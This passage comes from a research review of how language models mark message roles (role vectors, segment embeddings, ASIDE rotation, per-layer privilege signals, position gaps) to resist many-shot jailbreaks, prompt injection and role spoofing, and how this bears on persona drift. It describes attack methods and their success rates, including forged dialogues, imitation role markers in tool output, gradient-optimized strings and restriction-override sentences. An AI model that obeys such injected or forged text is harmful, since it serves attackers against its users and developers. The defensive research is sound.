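The two subtractions remove the components of *h* along both role directions. The last term adds the true role's direction, scaled by the strength *s* times the length of *h*. Suppose that *h* = (3, 4, 12), which has length 13, and that *s* is 0.5. The first coordinate is "user", the second is "assistant", and the third stands for everything else. For a token in a user message, the result is (6.5, 0, 12). If the 4 arose because the model had begun to represent a forged reply as assistant text, the marking has removed that component. The third coordinate stays the same.

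A simpler version added a role vector only once, to the embeddings that enter the first layer. Both versions used the model's own embeddings of the words "user" and "assistant" as the role vectors.

In the pilot, the researchers measured −log *P* for a harmful answer or an insult as the number of bad examples in the prompt grew. The examples were in the user's turn, with made-up speaker labels. A flatter curve means each further example does less to make the bad reply likely. The researchers also measured −log *P* for a proper reply to the same prompt, for replies in harmless conversations, and for a task where the model had to continue a number pattern.

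Adding the vectors to an untrained model flattened the curve, but it also made proper replies less likely. The researchers then tuned the model on about 2,000 examples with the vectors in place. Proper replies became more likely, and the curve was flatter than in a control model tuned on the same data without the vectors. Marking nearly every layer worked better than marking only the input.

The marked model also learned number patterns from examples more slowly than the control, especially when the vectors were present at many layers. This suggests the marking made the model discount examples in general. In the equation for many-shot attacks, the marking would have lowered the weight of each example rather than the prior probability of a bad persona. A library assistant with this side effect would resist a forged dialogue better, but it might also need more samples to learn a reader's preferred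 citation format.

The researchers suspected that introducing the vectors so late had caused the side effect. They proposed using role embeddings from the start of instruction tuning, when a model first learns what roles are.

### What role embeddings add to tuning

In an April 2025 paper, Ackerman and Panickssery got better results without role embeddings. They tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, including attacks followed by proper replies. They combined this with input sanitization, in which the provider strips real role tags from what a user types, so attackers have to use made-up ones. Two other models judged whether the tuned and untuned models' replies to the longest attacks were appropriate.

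| Test set | Untuned, genuine tags | Untuned, made-up tags | Tuned, genuine tags | Tuned, made-up tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 54–56% | 99% | 98% | 97–98% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 78–79% | 100% | 96% | 99–100% |
| Insults | 3–4% | 27–46% | 97–100% | 98–99% |

The ranges show where the two judges differed. Attacks had 48 examples, except in set 3, where they had 28.

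Tuning also changed the slope, although Anil and colleagues had found that it could not. For insults, tuning alone raised the slope from −0.013 to 0.001, and tuning with sanitization raised it to 0.005. A slope of zero or above means that more examples no longer make an insult more likely. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to their training data, in which half of the attacks used made-up tags inside a genuine user turn. They report that without such cases, the tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set.

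The results cover only prompts of at most 8,192 tokens. On one set of harmful questions, the slope was still negative after tuning, and by the paper's estimate, harmful answers to those questions would start to return at about 256 examples. Some of the benefit of sanitization may also have come from using a small model that could not make sense of unfamiliar tags. A larger model would probably understand them better.

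Unlike the pilot, this training left pattern learning intact, and the model refused fewer harmless requests than before. In long ordinary conversations, though, the judges preferred the untuned model's replies 53% of the time and the tuned model's 18–22%. The tuned model used fewer explanations and lists. Nobody measured the character itself, but this defence against bad examples had evidently also shifted the assistant's usual voice a little.

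In an appendix to the paper, the researchers report adding role vectors to this training. They tried the vector shown earlier to affect whether a model recognizes its own writing, vectors derived from genuine tags or from the text inside them, random vectors, and vectors that the model learned during tuning. They applied each kind at various layers and strengths. None reliably beat tuning alone, even at an earlier stage of the work, when tuning performed worse and left more room for improvement.

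The model could detect the vectors but had difficulty using them. In a preliminary exercise, the researchers showed it random tokens, half marked as the user's and half as the assistant's, and told it to repeat the assistant's. It learned to do this perfectly. It was much worse at identifying whether the user or the assistant had written a whole passage, and the training did not help it refuse many-shot attacks.

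Role embeddings therefore seem to add less than the January pilot suggested. The pilot's control was weak, since tuning without the embeddings sometimes made insults more likely. The training examples in which a forged dialogue contradicts its real tag may matter more than the embeddings.

### Where the role signal enters the model

Other researchers have built role signals mainly to stop prompt injection. An early version, *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), added one of four learned vectors to each token's embedding to mark it as system text, user text, outside data or the model's output. When the training data contained no attacks, the model with these vectors resisted an average of 66% of injections, compared with 51% for a model that had only special markers between the parts. When the training data did contain attacks, the model with only markers resisted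 99% of familiar kinds, which left almost no room for improvement. The vectors raised resistance to unfamiliar kinds from 83% to 90%.

Wu and colleagues also came closest to testing whether marking roles protects the character. They combined harmful requests with jailbreak prompts, some of which tell a model to play an AI without restrictions. With one set of training data, segment embeddings improved resistance in all six categories of harm, by up to 18 percentage points. The same model complied with about 10% more harmless requests, so it had not simply become more inclined to refuse. With another training set, segment embeddings made little difference. The test counted unsafe replies, which are weak evidence of the persona a model has adopted, because it can refuse while playing a character or comply in its ordinary voice. Wu and colleagues add that their method offers limited protection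 against attackers who adapt to it.

A vector added at the input to mark a token's role may fade in later layers. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, trained linear probes to tell instructions from data at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. With segment embeddings, which add such a vector, the probes were perfectly accurate at first, but in later layers they did about as well as probes on an ordinary model. ASIDE instead rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, turning each pair of numbers (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*), so every token has one embedding as an instruction and another as data. The rotation has no parameters to learn, and its mark stayed easier to read throughout the model.

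To test whether models used this marking, Zverev and colleagues placed a small extra command either among the instructions or in the data. Their separation score is the share of commands a model ignored in the data, counting only commands it followed when they were among the instructions. ASIDE raised the score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points across six models, though the training data contained no attacks. On two tests with commands hidden in outside text, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% and from 15.3% to 8.8%. It fell less on four tests in which users tried to override the system's instructions, and on one of these it did not fall at all. Segment embeddings brought little or no improvement in the same comparison.

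Another experiment shows that the model relied on the rotation. The researchers left an injected command in the data but gave it the instruction version of its embeddings, and the model obeyed it almost twice as often. The command's wording and position were the same, so the role signal must have caused the difference. This is stronger evidence than a probe can provide, though it concerns only the distinction between instructions and data.

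Another way to keep the signal from fading is to add it again at every layer. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, gave each layer *j* its own learned vector for each level of privilege *k*:

*x′ = x + s_{j,k}*.

This adds about 400,000 parameters to Llama 3.1 8B, or 0.005% of the total. Once training included attacks, every role signal they tested stopped almost all handwritten attacks. They therefore used a much stronger attack, which optimizes a string of tokens using the model's gradients. They report that the method reduced this attack's success rate by a factor of 1.6 to 9.2 relative to the next best method, but the rates they print for one model, 4% and 2.8%, differ by a factor of only 1.4.

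The training method mattered about as much as the signal. With ordinary supervised tuning and plain markers, the optimized attack succeeded 77% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B. Signals at every layer lowered this to 11.3%. Keeping the plain markers but training the model to prefer the right response over the hijacked one lowered it to 13%.

None of these encodings was designed to represent a character, and they differ in which sources they can tell apart.

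| Encoding | Sources it distinguishes | Nearest thing to a measure of character |
|---|---|---|
| Role vectors in the January pilot | User, assistant | Likelihood of insults and harmful replies |
| Segment embeddings | System, user, data, output | Safe replies to role-play jailbreaks |
| ASIDE | Instructions, data | None |
| Signals at every layer | System and user together, data, model's replies | None |

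The last row shows that a signal of authority can differ from a signal of source. Kariyappa and Suh give the model's own replies the lowest privilege, below outside data. This is sensible for deciding whose commands to obey, but the model also infers its persona from those replies. If it treated them as unimportant for every purpose, it might keep a less consistent character. The shared vector for system and user text also would not help a model distinguish a developer's description of the character from a user's attempt to change it.

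*Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) proposes a more radical design that replaces the single stream of tokens with a separate column for each role. At each step, the model reads and predicts a whole row across the columns, so it can keep thinking while the user is still typing. Each token's column identifies its source, so the format needs no markers between turns.

### Why a model may ignore a clean signal

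A correct signal is useful only if the model learns to rely on it. Suppose that a model judges whether a passage is user text or tool output from its style *s* and its role signal *t*, each of which is +1 for "user" and −1 for "tool":

*log odds of "user" = a s + b t*.

In ordinary training data, text sounds like the role it comes from, so *s* and *t* are equal and only the sum *a* + *b* matters. A model with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1 gives the right role a probability of 98%, and so does one with *a* = 0 and *b* = 4. If an attacker puts a command that sounds like a user's into a web page, then *s* = 1 and *t* = −1. The first model, which relies mostly on style, now gives "user" a probability of 88%, while the second gives it 2%.

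Pretraining probably teaches a model to rely on style. Web pages and books rarely contain anything like role tags, but guessing who is speaking from how they talk helps to predict almost any dialogue. The model would therefore enter post-training with a large *a* and a *b* close to zero. Because it already identifies most roles correctly, it makes few errors that would increase *b*. Role embeddings introduced at this stage have the same problem as tags. The model can even learn to cancel the new vector by subtracting it in an early layer.

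Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, give a similar explanation for the shortcuts they found in role training. They suggest that pretrained models mark the beginning of a text very well but handle the markers between messages poorly because they have seen so few of them. They did not test this by varying the pretraining.

The shortcuts are well documented. Wang and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples in which the system message gave a task and the user's text could be read as either material for that task or a new instruction. The tuned model resisted many attacks, but its answers hardly changed when they swapped the system and user text. It had learned to carry out certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, regardless of which role the request came from.

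Adding swapped examples to the training data fixed this but exposed another shortcut, in which the model treated whatever came first as the privileged instruction. In one test, the model resisted every attack until the researchers put a few general sentences before the key instruction, still within the system prompt. It then resisted fewer than half. Shifting only the key instruction's position numbers, without adding words, also weakened the model's resistance. This matches how Systemness faded with position in gpt-oss-20b.

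The remedy changes the position numbers that tokens already have. If the last system token has number *k*, the first user token gets *k* + 1 + *d* instead of *k* + 1, with *d* set to 256 or 512. This leaves a wide gap between the system and user parts but keeps the order within each. With the original training data, resistance to system prompt extraction rose from 33% to 62% in Llama and from 70% to 92% in Gemma. Resistance to another kind of attack rose only from 33% to 37% in Llama, and on one test Llama did slightly worse. Training the markers' embeddings had little effect. The study did not measure the effect on the assistant's character.

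Wang and colleagues also show that a defence can look like role perception when it is not. They tuned GPT-3.5 on data designed to teach the ranking of roles, then inserted a sentence telling it to ignore its restrictions. The tuned model refused the next request 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system prompt, which has the authority to lift the restrictions. Before the tuning, the rates were 100% and 74%, so the training had made the model less sensitive to role.

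### Training on conflicts between style and role

The algebra suggests training on many passages whose style contradicts their role, and rewarding the model for following the role. Then *a* and *b* no longer have the same effect, and training favours a higher *b*. The examples should test the model's behaviour, because the exercise with random tokens showed that a model can name the right role without behaving accordingly.

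Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, tried this remedy in a very small model. They trained it mostly on conversations without markers, to imitate pretraining, and then on conversations with genuine role markers. It performed almost perfectly on normal data, but it identified speakers by content and made little use of the markers. Next they added tool messages with content typical of users. The model learned to resist these, but imitation markers, which had previously had little effect, now fooled it easily because it relied on anything that resembled a marker.

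The experiment illustrates how a habit could survive from pretraining, but it does not show that this happens in large models. Edelman and colleagues chose the data mixture themselves and did not compare it with others. Their check on a real model supports the narrower point about transfer. They tuned one copy of Qwen3.5-27B against misleading content and another against imitation markers. Each did very well on new examples of the kind it was trained on. Training against imitation markers gave no protection from misleading content. Training against misleading content helped slightly with a few styles of imitation marker, reaching at most 36.2% accuracy, but did not help with Qwen's own style.

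Conflicts in the training data must therefore cover structure as well as style. Current frontier models apparently have not had enough of this training. When Edelman and colleagues combined misleading content with imitation structure in simple simulated tasks, the planted request succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. The tests were permissive because the tools passed on the attacker's text unfiltered. Edelman and colleagues also point out that earlier work on role embeddings, position gaps and separate streams did not test this kind of forgery.

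A role embedding that the software assigns should have an advantage here, because imitation markers inside a web page would still carry the vector for tool output. A model trained on conflicts could then learn one rule that covers both kinds of deception, though it is uncertain whether it would. One group explored architectural role signals in 2026, including attention heads restricted to certain roles, and found only small gains over ordinary baselines in its pilots.

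The software can also use its record of roles without changing the model. Edelman and colleagues trained a probe to estimate whether the model represents each token as tool output, then compared the estimate with the true role and raised an alarm when the two differed. The probe worked best when they trained it on conversations made of random tokens, and it separated clean text from successful forgeries almost perfectly, though its training included no attacks. A similar probe for assistant text might catch a rude chatbot's transcript before it affects the library assistant's tone. It would not flag disturbing text that really comes from the person it appears to come from.

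### Forged replies, assigned personas and real users

No published study seems to have measured persona drift in a model with stronger role encoding. *ContextEcho*, for instance, did not vary how its 23 models encode roles. We can therefore only infer how role embeddings would affect the character, and the answer depends on what causes the drift.

Marking every token's role is most promising as a defence against forged replies inside a user message. Every token of such a reply would carry the user's mark, so a model that relied on the mark would not treat the reply as its own past behaviour. The forged replies could still influence the model as any user's examples do.

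The benefit disappears if the forged replies are in genuine assistant turns. The software would give them the assistant's vector, and a model that trusted role embeddings might accept them more readily than before. Developers could avoid this by using separate marks for tokens the model generated and tokens someone else put in its turn, since the software around the model can record which are which. Even then, the model would need training to treat a prefill as weaker evidence about itself, and that training could interfere with legitimate uses of prefills.

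For personas in a system prompt, role embeddings should counteract the loss of authority with position. The last sentence of a long description would carry the same mark as the first. They might also help against fading attention. Take an attention head that spreads its weight evenly over 2,000 tokens, of which 100 are the system prompt. The prompt gets 5%. If the role vector lets the head raise the score of every system token by 3, each one's weight relative to other tokens grows by a factor of *e*³, or about 20, and the prompt's share becomes

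100 × 20 / (100 × 20 + 1,900) ≈ 51%.

At 20,000 tokens the share would be about 9%, compared with 0.5% without the boost. The boost would slow the fading of the prompt but not stop it.

A customer agent might then be less likely to start acting like a seller, and the library assistant might stay warm longer. But a malicious persona in the system prompt would also last longer.

Genuine user messages are the hardest case for role embeddings. The emotional messages that caused drift in the experiments of Lu and colleagues were already in user turns. Marking each word of a bereaved reader's message as the reader's would therefore not correct any mistake by the model, and activation capping or character training addresses the drift more directly. If the software later replaced the conversation with a summary, the marking could become less informative, because a single message would carry one role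 for everything that several speakers had said. *ContextEcho* found that such summaries do not reliably undo drift.

Role embeddings could reduce this kind of drift if account A is right, because a fixed mark would help the model recognise even its unusual replies as assistant text. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same data, one with role embeddings at every layer and one without. They would first check that the marked copy used its role embeddings by swapping them on an injected command, as Zverev and colleagues did. They would then run both copies through the same therapy-like conversations and track their positions on the Assistant Axis. Less drift in the marked copy would favour account A, while equal drift in both copies, together with better resistance to injection in the marked one, would favour accounts B and C.

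The choice of vectors could spoil this test. The January pilot used the embedding of the word "assistant", which may be associated with a helpful character as well as with a turn in the conversation, so adding it to every token of a reply could directly steer the model towards the assistant character. Random vectors at right angles to the Assistant Axis would avoid this problem at the point where they are added. A third copy, with the two roles' vectors assigned at random, would show how much adding any vector changes the character by itself.
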